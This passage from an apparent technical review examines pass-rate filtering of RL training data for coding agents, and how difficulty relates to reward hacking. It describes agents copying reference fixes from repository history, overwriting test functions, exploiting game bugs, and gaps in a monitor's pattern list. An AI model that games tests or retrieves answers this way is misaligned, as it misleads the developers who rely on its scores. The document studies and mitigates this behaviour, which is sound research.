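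The amount of gradient doesn't explain the scores. The filtered set had the largest share of groups that produced a gradient, at 71%, compared with 66% for the audited set and 62% for the original. It also had the highest reward during training, so a developer who looked only at the training curves would have picked it.

All of these runs used one 9-billion-parameter model, one collection and one training recipe. The original sample was also cleaner than raw SWE-Gym, because Zhang and colleagues had already excluded items with vague issues or pull requests that PAIChecker's annotators considered defective. The benefit of auditing may therefore be larger on unscreened data. The benchmarks also contain faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit that found tests rejecting correct fixes in most of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often fail. They assume that such errors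 affect all four sets alike.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that auditing cost at least $1.30 per item, not counting GPT's agent runs, which was far less than the cost of building an item. A single rating without any execution agreed with the final verdict on 91% of items for Claude and 95% for GPT, so a much simpler audit might catch most of the same faults. Zhang and colleagues didn't train on a set built that way.

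### Wrong patches that pass

The audit also looked for the opposite error, wrong patches that pass the original tests. The 9B model produced 1,854 distinct passing patches on the audited items. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as a false positive only if both auditing models labeled it wrong and a script confirmed it. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patched code, which shows that the patch broke something that used to work.

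By this rule, 26% of the passing patches were false positives. Both models agreed that 37% were correct, and the remaining 37% were undecided. The rule misses patches that break nothing but fix only part of the bug, so the true share of false positives could be higher. It could also be lower, since the two human checkers each saw 15 patches flagged as false positives, and one rejected only 10 of them and the other 12.

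An item's difficulty is a poor predictor of whether a passing patch is a false positive. Between 19 and 36% of passing patches were false positives at every pass count from one to seven out of eight. Requiring at least one pass is therefore weak evidence that an item is solvable. Of the 432 items with a passing patch, 224 had at least one false positive.

To see whether better tests would help, Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts into 493 new tests covering 143 of the 512 audited items. When they trained with these tests, the average reward on those items fell by about 13 points. The reward fell by about as much when they applied the new tests to patches from the earlier runs, which had trained without them, so the drop doesn't show that the model learned to write better patches. The model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often in the two runs they compared.

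The benchmark scores didn't change detectably either. The extra tests made no difference on SWE-bench Verified, and the 1.1-point gain on SWE-bench Pro comes from one run that scored 61.6%, while the other two scored about 55%. The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong patches might not score any higher.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which false positives did lasting damage. Those models could trigger a false positive at will by writing a certain word. The wrong patches in SWE-Gym are probably ordinary mistakes that the tests miss, and a mistake that passes on one item does not help on the next. The training runs fit this explanation, since the new tests rejected about 19% of passing patches on the 143 items throughout training. That share should have grown if the model had been learning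 to exploit weak tests.

### Stronger tests in *Arctic-SWE*

Liu and colleagues did find a benefit from stronger tests. They started with 21,099 coding items from three collections and kept the 17,861 whose reference fix passed the usual check. For each item, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B then wrote both plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differ from the reference, and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 items, or 30%, a wrong patch earned the full reward.

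One of these items comes from Pillow, a Python library for images. According to the issue, a function for inverting images crashes on black-and-white ones. The only test for the fix calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged gets full reward.

Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests on 4,889 of these items and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on them twice, once with the original tests and once with the new ones. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the one trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5% in the first 350 steps.

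Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, but the 3.6-point gap is larger than the roughly 2 points they report between repeated runs of the same recipe. Their result is compatible with the null result from SWE-Gym. Every item in their experiment had a test that a wrong patch could pass, and the new tests check whether the patch resolves the issue. The new SWE-Gym tests covered only 28% of the items, checked only for things the patch broke, and caught a quarter of the known false positives.

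They also compared 7,500 items that passed their whole audit with 7,500 that had passed only the usual check. The model trained on audited items scored higher at all five points where they compared the two. But the audit had rejected over 90% of the items in the second set, so the comparison probably exaggerates what an audit would add to an ordinary collection.

One of their smaller experiments tests a pass-rate filter directly. During training on R2E-Gym, another collection, the filter permanently dropped any item that had no pass in three consecutive groups of eight rollouts. Over ten checkpoints, the model averaged 53.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the filter and 53.9% without it, a difference within the noise. As in SWE-Gym, dropping these items saved rollouts and made no measurable difference to the model.

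Dropping items that always pass may remove some the model hasn't solved, and the model can get worse at those it no longer practices. These runs permanently removed an item once all eight rollouts passed. By step 250, this had removed 41% of the items with the original tests but only 29% with the stronger ones, so some items were probably removed because wrong patches had passed. A later run also showed forgetting. The 4-billion-parameter model's average reward on items it no longer practiced fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500, while a 9-billion-parameter model hardly declined.

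### When the fix is in the repository

An agent can easily pass an overly strict test by copying the reference fix, even when the test is hard to pass honestly. Many of the environments that Liu and colleagues used contained a copy of that fix. Each item starts from an old version of the code, but the repository also stored the later history, including the developers' fix. An agent could find the fix with a single command, without internet access.

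In one run of a 9-billion-parameter model with this history in place, the share of rollouts that looked at later versions rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Looking at them raised average reward by about 0.30, so training reinforced the shortcut.

Copying the reference fix could defeat a pass-rate filter on the items it is supposed to catch. If a test requires an error message that the issue doesn't state, the model may never pass while it works from the issue. Rollouts that copy the fix also reproduce the message, which makes the item look solvable. Liu and colleagues didn't track individual items to see whether this happened, but the reference fix passes by construction, however unreasonable the test is.

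Liu and colleagues now delete the later history before each rollout, as Zhang and colleagues did before their audit. The cleanup can fail without a visible error. In one earlier run, Liu and colleagues discovered only after 240 steps that the cleanup wasn't in place, and they now check that no later versions remain.

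## Qwen's coding agents: low-quality unsolved tasks and passes won by shortcuts

In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team published *The Verification Horizon*, an account of how it builds rewards for its coding agents. In the team's data, items that a model never solved were often faulty, which supports dropping them. But some passes on other items came from solutions that the agent looked up, and a pass-rate filter would count those passes as evidence that the items are sound.

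The items come from GitHub pull requests, like those in SWE-Gym, and an automated pipeline checks each item's tests against the developers' fix. The Qwen Team doesn't rely on this check alone, because the purpose of a change often depends on discussions and project conventions that the issue leaves out.

### A judge that explores the repository

The Qwen Team built an agent that judges the quality of each item. It receives the issue, the tests, a working copy of the repository and, in some versions, the developers' fix. It can read files and run commands before rating the item. It rates whether the instruction is clear enough for an engineer to attempt a meaningful fix, and whether the tests match the instruction, are too strict or are too lenient.

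One item fails on clarity because its entire instruction is "do-while loop", but its tests also require support for bitwise operators. Another, from the plasma physics library PlasmaPy, has a clear instruction but the wrong tests. The issue reports that importing the library fails when an optional package is missing. The tests check unrelated physics calculations, so a patch that only repairs the import doesn't change the test results.

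To measure the judge's accuracy, the Qwen Team labeled a set of items by hand. The table shows three versions of the judge, each using the majority verdict from three votes by Qwen-Max, a large Alibaba model. Precision is the share of judge-approved items that the human annotators also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved items that the judge also approved.

| What the judge receives | Clear instruction: precision | Clear instruction: recall | Matching tests: precision | Matching tests: recall |
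|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item | 96% | 92% | 73% | 77% |
| The item and worked examples | 100% | 86% | 79% | 79% |
| The item, examples and the developers' fix | 100% | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Tests are much harder to judge than instructions. When the last version approves an item's tests, the annotators disagree about one time in four, so a fair number of items with bad tests would pass the filter. The sample also appears small, since the percentages are consistent with a set in which only 47 items had matching tests. If so, seeing the fix led the judge to approve four more sound items but also three more faulty ones. A judge that has seen the fix may accept tests that require what the fix does, even if the issue never mentions it. The SWE-Gym audit guarded against this by writing alternative patches and running the tests on them.

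### Quality by solve rate

The Qwen Team then grouped the items in SWE-ReBench, another collection built from GitHub, by how often an internal version of Qwen3-Turbo had solved them. Low-quality items made up a much larger share of the never-solved group, while high-quality items dominated the groups with high solve rates. The Qwen Team concludes that a solve rate that stays at zero shouldn't be attributed to difficulty alone, which agrees with the SWE-Gym audit.

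The judge's instructions don't include solve rates, so it can't have marked items as bad just because they went unsolved. It could still mistake difficulty for poor quality, for example if a short issue about an unfamiliar codebase seems unclear. The accuracy figures cover all the labeled items together, so they don't show whether the judge makes more mistakes on hard ones.

The groups with high solve rates may also contain more low-quality items than they appear to. Overly lenient tests raise an item's solve rate, just as overly strict ones lower it, and Liu and colleagues found that 30% of items had tests that accept a wrong patch. A judge that mostly reads the tests would probably miss many of these items.

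### Training with and without the judge

The Qwen Team trained an internal version of Qwen-Turbo with and without the quality filter. The filter improved performance on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The two models did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

This is evidence for filtering by quality, but it provides little evidence about filtering by pass rate. The judge also removes faulty items that the model sometimes passes, and in SWE-Gym those items supplied nearly all of the gradient from flawed tests. The Qwen Team didn't compare the judge with a rule that drops only never-solved items, so that simpler rule might have worked as well or had no effect. The filtered set was probably also easier, since the judge rejects never-solved items more often than others.

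Other developers use model judges in the same way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that rejects an item if any of three verdicts is negative. This should let through fewer faulty items than a majority vote would, but also discard more sound ones.

### Passes from a retrieved solution

The Qwen Team had already removed later history from the repositories and cut off network access for items that didn't need it. An automated reviewer then searched Qwen-Turbo's rollouts on the training data for seven kinds of behavior that might earn the reward without ordinary debugging.

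| Behavior | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an explicit solution, such as the developers' patch | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up outside information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch based on how the grader might work | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or their expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
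| Changing the test configuration or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |

Rollouts that retrieved a solution had a pass rate 12 points above average, while those that tampered with the tests or their configuration were 13 to 19 points below average. The Qwen Team takes the low pass rates as a sign that its precautions work. Another likely reason is that agents tamper when they are stuck, and would fail more often anyway.

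Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found something like this when he gave nine models 20 problems from large open-source projects. His sandbox contained no solutions, but nearly every model searched for one, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models tended to search on harder problems. Gui's totals are probably too high because they include some searches that may be innocent, such as listing installed packages. But if the agents in Qwen's data also retrieve solutions mostly on hard items, the 12-point gap understates how much retrieval helps.

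Gui picked these problems because rewards varied a lot between attempts. Pass-rate filters keep items for the same reason, so they may favor the items on which agents are most likely to look for the answer.

### How one retrieved pass changes an item's status

Retrieved solutions account for only about 5% of the accepted rollouts in Qwen's data. But many filters keep any item with at least one pass, and developers tend to treat that pass as proof that the item is solvable. For example, Liu and colleagues wanted a "small, solvable subset" for testing their training system, and chose 160 items that a model had passed at least once in four attempts.

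A retrieved solution breaks this inference, since the developers' fix passes even unreasonable tests, such as the physics tests on the PlasmaPy item.

Suppose honest work never passes an item, but agents retrieve a solution and pass with it as often as they do on average in Qwen's data. Each rollout then has a 0.043 × 0.723 = 3.1% chance of passing. The item gets at least one pass in 8 attempts 22% of the time, in 16 attempts 40% of the time, and in 64 attempts 87% of the time. For math problems, more attempts made a zero pass rate better evidence of a fault. With coding agents, more attempts also give the agent more chances to find the answer, so a developer who raises the number of attempts to avoid discarding hard items will also keep most of the impossible ones.

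### Whether those items were impossible

The 72.3% pass rate doesn't show that the agents needed the solutions they retrieved. It pools rollouts from many items, and an agent may look up the fix for a bug it could have repaired itself. Other rollouts may well have solved the same items without looking up the fix.

Benchmark results suggest that this is common. In 2026, Jain reported that Cursor, which makes a code editor, had audited Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Its score was 87.1%, so retrieval accounted for about 55 points. When Cursor sealed off the later history and restricted internet access, the score fell by 14 points, to 73.0%. If the restrictions worked, the model could solve on its own about three quarters of the problems whose fixes it had been looking up. The rest may have been too hard for it or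 impossible, and the score doesn't show which.

The habit also depends on the setting. In Gui's sandbox, which blocked the network and allowed only reading, Opus 4.8 showed suspicious behavior on one of the 20 problems, and Gui considers that case ordinary engineering.

A developer would have to compare rollouts on the same item to find out which training items are impossible. If the only rollouts that pass are ones that retrieved a solution, the item is suspect, and the developer could then audit its tests to see whether it is faulty or just hard. The Qwen Team breaks its results down by behavior rather than by item, so readers can't tell from them which items are impossible.

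### Penalizing retrieved solutions

The Qwen Team responded by adding a monitor to training. It checks the full record of each rollout, including commands, network access and edits, against a list of suspicious patterns and lowers the reward when it finds a match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent rollouts, giving priority to those that passed or triggered the monitor. Any new kind of shortcut it finds repeatedly also goes on the list.

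To test the monitor, the Qwen Team compared training with and without it on three benchmarks, using a different version of Qwen-Turbo from the one in the filtering experiment. A pass counts as hacked if the monitor flags the rollout and as clean otherwise. On average, hacked passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% of all rollouts, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The last column shows the total of hacked and clean passes.

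| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

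The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer looking only at that number would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. As in Jain's audit, most of the hacking seems to have been unnecessary, since hacked passes fell by 28 points while clean passes rose by 20, making up about 72% of the loss.

The monitored model isn't necessarily much better at repairing code, though. Among rollouts that the monitor didn't flag, the unmonitored model passed about 65% and the monitored one 61%. The unmonitored model probably looked up solutions to the harder problems, which would inflate the pass rate of its remaining rollouts. Even so, much of the 20-point rise must come from the model taking shortcuts less often. The unmonitored model's clean pass rate also dropped sharply late in training, so an earlier comparison would have shown a smaller difference.

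The same monitor sets the penalty in training and identifies clean passes in the test, so if the model learns a shortcut that isn't on the monitor's list, passes that use it count as clean. Updating the list makes this less likely, but an independent check would be better, such as running both models without access to the network or the later history, as Cursor did.

It isn't always clear what belongs on such a list. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe an agent that searched for problems similar to its task and found a related program on the program author's website. The program had inspired the task, but the task wasn't a direct copy of it. They point out that relating a problem to an already solved one is a key skill in software engineering, and they don't think this case can be dismissed as cheating.

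A monitor could also improve a pass-rate filter if developers counted flagged passes as failures when measuring pass rates. An item that agents pass only by retrieving the solution would then have a pass rate of zero, and the filter would drop it. The Qwen Team describes using its monitor only to correct rewards.

### Leaks in other training environments

Adams and colleagues at Poolside, another developer of coding models, became suspicious when a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend but not on other benchmarks. The model had found the reference solutions in the repositories' later history. After they removed that history, they found agents searching for solutions online.

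*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the same sequence in training. Its developers found 60 environments that revealed some form of the reference solution, most often through feedback shown to the agent. They also removed later history from their coding environments, but in a subsequent audit, agents still fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions on one collection.

Shortcuts can affect rewards much more than they did in Qwen's data. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on CodeWorld, a collection of items that ask for a whole new feature. In one early run, agents recovered exposed reference code in 12.3% of all rollouts but in 42.8% of those that earned a reward. By these figures, a rollout that recovered the code was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. The gap may be this large because agents rarely passed these items without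 a shortcut. In a check before training, a model failed all eight attempts on 82% of them.

The developers removed the leaks they had identified, but with their way of choosing items, a single leaked pass could matter a lot. *Maco-RL* keeps never-solved items in a separate pool with a limited share of the rollouts. Once an item has a pass, it moves permanently to a second pool, which favors items with pass rates near 25%. In one experiment on CodeWorld, the second pool had about a fifth as many items as the first and three times the budget, so its items came up about 14 times as often on average. If leaked code let one rollout pass an impossible item, the item would stay in the second pool even if no rollout ever passed it again.

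## Planted loopholes: how task difficulty affects the learning of a shortcut

The developers of coding agents found shortcuts in their training runs after the fact, so they couldn't tell how much an item's difficulty contributed to the model learning one. Researchers who plant a loophole can vary the difficulty and count every use. In most of these experiments, models exploit the loophole sooner or more often when honest attempts rarely earn the reward. This matters because a pass-rate filter can keep a hard item for as long as the shortcut is spreading.

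### A secret reward for the word "silver"

The simplest experiments appear in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Prime Intellect, a company that sells training services, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write short texts under rules that a program can check. A text on the benefits of exercise, for example, must have exactly five sentences, all in lowercase and without commas. The visible reward depends on how well the text follows the rules. A hidden reward pays for one arbitrary word, such as "silver", which the prompt never mentions. The model trains on a weighted sum of the two:

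$$\text{reward} = (1 - w) \cdot \text{visible} + w \cdot \text{hidden}$$

The visible score runs from 0 to 1. The hidden score is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of the hidden reward.

Prime Intellect then changed how it calculated the visible score but kept the prompt and the hidden reward the same. The last column gives the number of training steps before half of the texts contained the word.

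| Rule for the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps to 50% use of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Text must follow every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Following any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The top row is the closest to an impossible item. Almost no text earns any visible reward, so the differences in reward within a group come only from the word, and the model learns to use it. When some texts follow the rules better than others, the update also reflects those differences, and the model picks up the word more slowly. Prime Intellect describes this as a competition for the gradient.

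Adding a rule against the letter "v" sped up the hacking, even though any text containing "silver" breaks it. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible score stopped improving, and the hidden reward was again the easiest to raise.

The table gives a single number for each setup, so the smaller gaps, such as 51 against 58 steps, may be noise. Having a task the model could improve on delayed the shortcut here but didn't prevent it, since even the slowest setup reached 50% by step 77.

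Training can also amplify a shortcut that is rare at first. In a separate test, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with no rules to follow. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and reached half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 47.7% of stories after 100 steps, still rising. The starting rates are all consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared exactly once. At that rate, a batch of 128 stories contains the word about once every five steps, which was enough for training to amplify it.

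### LeetCode problems with an open loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a loophole that is closer to a broken verifier than a bonus word is, and that a careless developer could plausibly leave in a coding environment. The model, Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems from LeetCode, and the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines its own run_tests, that function replaces the real one. A replacement that does nothing, or that prints results without checking them, earns the full reward.

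Wong and colleagues started with medium and hard problems and kept those whose reference solution passed every test, which is the usual standard for a sound problem. The model then attempted each problem 16 times. They dropped the problems it always solved but kept those it never solved, so they applied only the upper cutoff of a pass-rate filter. The training set had 992 problems with an average pass rate of 20%.

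They did ten training runs with GRPO, each with the problems in a different order. Each run lasted 400 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. A rollout counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones, and a run counts as hacked once hacks outnumber correct solutions, which happened in all ten runs.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers before training, or about one attempt every four steps at this batch size. Hacking still became common within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked in 79% of their answers on test problems.

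Every problem has a solution that passes the real tests, so a model can learn a shortcut without training on impossible items. A valid reference solution shows that honest work can pass, and a pass rate shows how often the model passes, but neither shows whether a shortcut can pass too.

Wong and colleagues then varied the difficulty, with the loophole still open on every problem. For the medium set, they drew 992 problems at random from the collection before dropping the mastered ones, and the average pass rate was 38%. The easy set contains the 992 easiest problems, with an average pass rate of 49%.

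On the easy set, the model learned the shortcut in only six of the ten runs. If difficulty made no difference, all four clean runs would fall in the easy set about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that difficulty matters. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average than on the hard set, which is a much clearer difference. Training on the easy set for another 400 steps hardly changed the results, which suggests that the model wasn't just slow to find the shortcut in the clean runs.

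Comparing the hard and medium sets roughly shows the effect of a filter, since the main difference between them is whether the mastered problems have been removed. Wong and colleagues report that hacking was more frequent and started earlier on harder sets, though they only detail the differences between the easy and hard sets. If this pattern holds, dropping mastered problems makes a shortcut easier to learn. Dynamic sampling drops them at every step, and most filters applied before training drop them once.

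### What one hacked pass earns

Difficulty should matter because GRPO gives each passing rollout a smaller advantage when more rollouts in its group pass. If one rollout in a group of 16 hacks the tests, its advantage shrinks as more of the other 15 solve the problem honestly.

| Honest passes among the other 15 | Advantage of the hacked pass | Combined advantage of the honest passes |
|---|---|---|
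| 0 | +3.87 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.73 | +5.2 |
| 7 | +1.00 | +7.0 |
| 12 | +0.48 | +5.8 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

The hack gets the largest possible advantage on items that the model can't solve, where honest attempts earn nothing. On items that the model always solves, the hack earns no more than an honest attempt.

This is the best argument for keeping items of middle difficulty, where the combined push toward honest solutions is strongest. Prime Intellect makes the same argument from its own results and calls this range the "goldilocks zone". By this reasoning, a filter that keeps items with pass rates of, say, 30–70% would protect against shortcuts even on items with an open loophole, because honest solutions would usually outweigh the occasional hack.

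### Does middle difficulty protect?

Both sets of training experiments suggest that hard items are dangerous, but their results on easy items seem to conflict. Prime Intellect's model learned the word faster when it had already mastered the visible task than when it could still improve at it. Wong and colleagues found less hacking on a set that included many easier problems.

The likely reason is how each setup rewards the shortcut. Prime Intellect adds the hidden reward to the visible one, so even a perfect text scores higher if it contains "silver". On LeetCode, a correct solution already gets as much reward as a hack can. Most items in RLVR have a pass/fail verifier and work like the LeetCode problems, so mastered items should be harmless there, and the argument for a middle band only supports removing hard items. Mastered items would become a risk again if the reward included other parts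 that a model could inflate, such as a bonus for style.

Giving honest attempts more reward doesn't always reduce hacking either. Wong and colleagues also tried rewarding each solution for the share of tests it passed. An honest attempt at a hard problem could then get some reward, though a partial solution still got less than a hack. The first hacks got smaller advantages, and hacking started slightly later, but the delay wasn't statistically significant and the models ended up hacking about as much as before.

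Hacking earns more reward than the average honest attempt at any difficulty. Without a monitor, a successful hack on LeetCode earns 3.5 points, including 0.5 for code that compiles. Assuming the code always compiles, honest attempts average about 1.1 points at a 20% pass rate and 2.0 at 49%. An easier set narrows the gap from 2.4 points to 1.5, but a model that has found the hack can still raise its reward by using it more.

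Correct solutions can also help the shortcut spread. Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to remove every hacked rollout from training, defined as one that passed its own tests but failed the real ones. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. In one of these runs, most of the remaining rollouts also overwrote the tests, but either solved the problem correctly or failed even their own tests. The correct ones earned the reward, so training reinforced the overwriting along with the solution. Filtering to a middle band of pass rates leaves plenty of correct solutions, any of which could reinforce overwriting in the same way.

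The benefit of easier items also varied with the task. Wong and colleagues built a medical chat environment in which a wrong answer earns half credit if it agrees with a diagnosis the patient suggests. Easier questions reduced hacking when combined with changes to the monitor that penalizes hacking. In a third environment, the model writes short biographies and can raise its reward by inventing details. Easier subjects slightly increased hacking under one kind of monitor. The biography reward is a sum of several scores, like Prime Intellect's, so this exception may have the same cause, but the effect was too small to tell.

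Training on items of middle difficulty probably slows the learning of a shortcut, mostly because it excludes items where only the shortcut earns a reward. It protects much less well than closing the loophole.

### More cheating on harder games

The same pattern appears in models that have finished training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put five models in text games with planted shortcuts that a program can detect. One is a solution file hidden in a file system that the model can explore. The other is a bug in the game's code. In their version of Wordle, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word, the game fills out any guess that is too short with letters from the secret word.

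The experiment covered three games at five levels of difficulty, with ten attempts per model at each level. Harder versions of Wordle allowed fewer guesses (from six down to two), harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi had more disks (from three up to seven), and harder sliding puzzles started with the tiles more shuffled. Hack rates rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

In one printed example, a model playing Wordle with two guesses reads the game's source code, notes how few guesses it has, finds the bug and plans to exploit it. With so few guesses, the game is nearly unsolvable by honest play, which wins mostly by luck.

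These were evaluations, so no model learned anything from its hacks. They show that models are more likely to try a shortcut on hard tasks, where a training run would get its first hacked passes, but not how fast training would then reinforce the shortcut. Harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding puzzle also take more moves, which gives a model more chances to explore, but this can't explain the increase in Wordle. Roth and colleagues count opening the hidden file as a hack even if the model was only exploring, so the rates may overstate deliberate cheating.

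Newer models behave similarly on more realistic work. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, left the solution and tests in a folder for each of 89 command-line tasks and warned five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, not to exploit any vulnerability. The models opened the folder more often on harder tasks, meaning those that took longer on average. Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a session, so models don't always wait until honest work has stalled, although those in Gui's sandbox typically did.

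The pattern has exceptions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hack rates were lower on LeetCode than on HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems, because the harder problems also made the hack harder to carry out. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) likewise describes training runs in which a model took longer to learn a loophole that required some calculation. Learning a shortcut seems to depend on how easy it is compared with honest work. A hard item may therefore be fairly safe if its shortcut is also hard, but not if the shortcut is trivial.

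*BAITBENCH* (2026) includes a deliberately impossible task, in which agents have to classify data that contains no usable signal. Judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of their verdicts on this task, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% on two tasks with other kinds of leaks. However, the agents often read the test labels and used them to choose between models, and the judges had instructions not to count that by itself if the final solution didn't contain the leaked labels and scored near chance on held-out data. The low rate is therefore not strong evidence against a link between impossibility and cheating.

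### When a variance filter keeps the item

Dynamic sampling can let an impossible item back into training once a shortcut produces a pass, and these experiments suggest how that would happen. This is an inference from their results and the filter's rule, since none of these studies tested it directly.

If the model tries a working shortcut in 0.09% of rollouts, the rate at which Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to before training, a filter with groups of 16 at first keeps the item on only about one visit in 70. It keeps the item more often as the model learns to use the shortcut, from this item or others with the same loophole. Once half of the rollouts use the shortcut, the filter keeps the item on practically every visit. It regularly drops the item again only when nearly every rollout hacks, and by then the model has learned the shortcut.

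Prime Intellect measured this rise and fall directly. The hidden reward varied most within groups when between 34 and 58% of the texts contained "silver", within two steps of the point where the word took over. The variation then collapsed as nearly every text used it. On a pass/fail item that only the shortcut can pass, the variance of the reward is h(1 − h), where h is the share of rollouts that use the shortcut successfully. This also peaks at one half. A narrow band of 0.3 to 0.7, applied at each step, would therefore admit the item when its hacked passes have the most influence on the model. The band protects training only if pass rates reflect honest work, which they no longer do once the shortcut appears.

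If developers ran an offline difficulty filter before the model began using the shortcut regularly, the filter would almost always remove such an item permanently. At a shortcut rate of 0.09%, the model has a 98.6% chance of failing all 16 attempts at the item. Items that the model can solve without the shortcut would stay in the training set, and their loopholes would remain exploitable.

None of these studies tests the lower cutoff of a pass-rate filter by comparing training with and without never-solved items while a known loophole is open. Wong and colleagues' easy set excludes the hardest problems but also brings back mastered ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing never-solved items.

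*ProRetrieval* (2026) trains a model to write search programs, with no planted loophole, and compares GRPO with DAPO, which includes dynamic sampling. Both runs reached about the same peak, but the GRPO run deteriorated after step 550 as the model found degenerate programs that exploited the reward. The DAPO run stayed stable. The paper credits both dynamic sampling and DAPO's looser limit on upward changes in token probability, so dynamic sampling may have contributed little.

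*LightningRL* (2026) compares training with and without a dynamic sampling filter, a variant of DAPO's, on a model that generates several tokens at once and earns rewards for both accuracy and speed. Training eventually collapsed without the filter and remained stable with it. When every rollout in a group is wrong, only the speed reward distinguishes them, which according to the paper often leads to reward hacking. But the filter drops groups whose total rewards are nearly equal, so it would still keep a group of wrong answers generated at very different speeds. DAPO's original rule, which counts correct answers, would drop that group.

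## Checks that look beyond the pass rate: P1-VL, Beam and Kimi k1.5

A pass rate shows how often rollouts pass but not why. Some developers look for the reason by testing whether a model can guess the answer or by having another model inspect the item. Other researchers put never-solved items back into training, so the faulty ones begin to influence the model.

### Guessing without reasoning

Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a way to screen out items that a model can pass without reasoning correctly. The team noticed that some complex problems have simple answers, which a model can reach through incorrect reasoning. It therefore excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from training. For general question-answering items, it also had a model guess the answer without writing out its reasoning, and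 removed the item if any of eight guesses was right.

Guessable items get some passes, so a zero-pass filter misses them. The guessing test also doesn't require knowing whether the answer key is correct. If the key wrongly lists 2 and the model often guesses 2, the guesses will match the key and the test will probably remove the item.

| Chance that one guess matches the key | Chance that eight guesses remove the item |
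|---|---|
| 50% (true/false) | 99.6% |
| 25% (four options) | 90% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 2% | 15% |

The test works best on items that a model guesses correctly about half the time, which are the items pass-rate bands are worst at filtering out. It misses most items that the model guesses correctly only rarely. It would probably also miss the babysitting problem, because the model reached 132 through several lines of bad arithmetic and might never have guessed it outright. It also removes sound, difficult problems whose answer happens to be 0 or 1. According to the Kimi Team, allowing eight guesses removes most easily hacked prompts, but the team gives no count or error rate.

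The team's sampling rule makes the test more important. During training, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to 1 − s, where s is the model's success rate on it. An item the model never solves is drawn twice as often as one it solves half the time, and ten times as often as one it solves 90% of the time. An impossible item therefore uses a lot of computation and gets many chances at a lucky pass.

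Later recipes have similar exclusions. Mistral rewrote its multiple-choice questions, and Gao and colleagues removed both multiple-choice and true/false questions. It is less clear how many developers kept the guessing test itself.

### Physics problems that failed 72 times

*P1-VL*, which presents a model for physics olympiads, filters problems by having a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt each one 72 times. It removes problems with a pass rate above 0.7 as trivial and sends those with no passes to a recovery step.

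Many of these problems depend on a figure. One from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad asks for the force needed to hold a tube in a water bath in the position shown as "case b". If the figure is missing or shows a different setup, nobody can solve the problem, and its pass rate looks the same as that of a problem that is just too hard.

In the recovery step, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checks that the question matches its image and that no physical condition or numerical value is missing. It also rewrites ambiguous descriptions. The developers discard any question it can't recover. The step separates hard problems from malformed ones by reading the statement, so nobody has to solve the problem. This takes little work, but it has two gaps.

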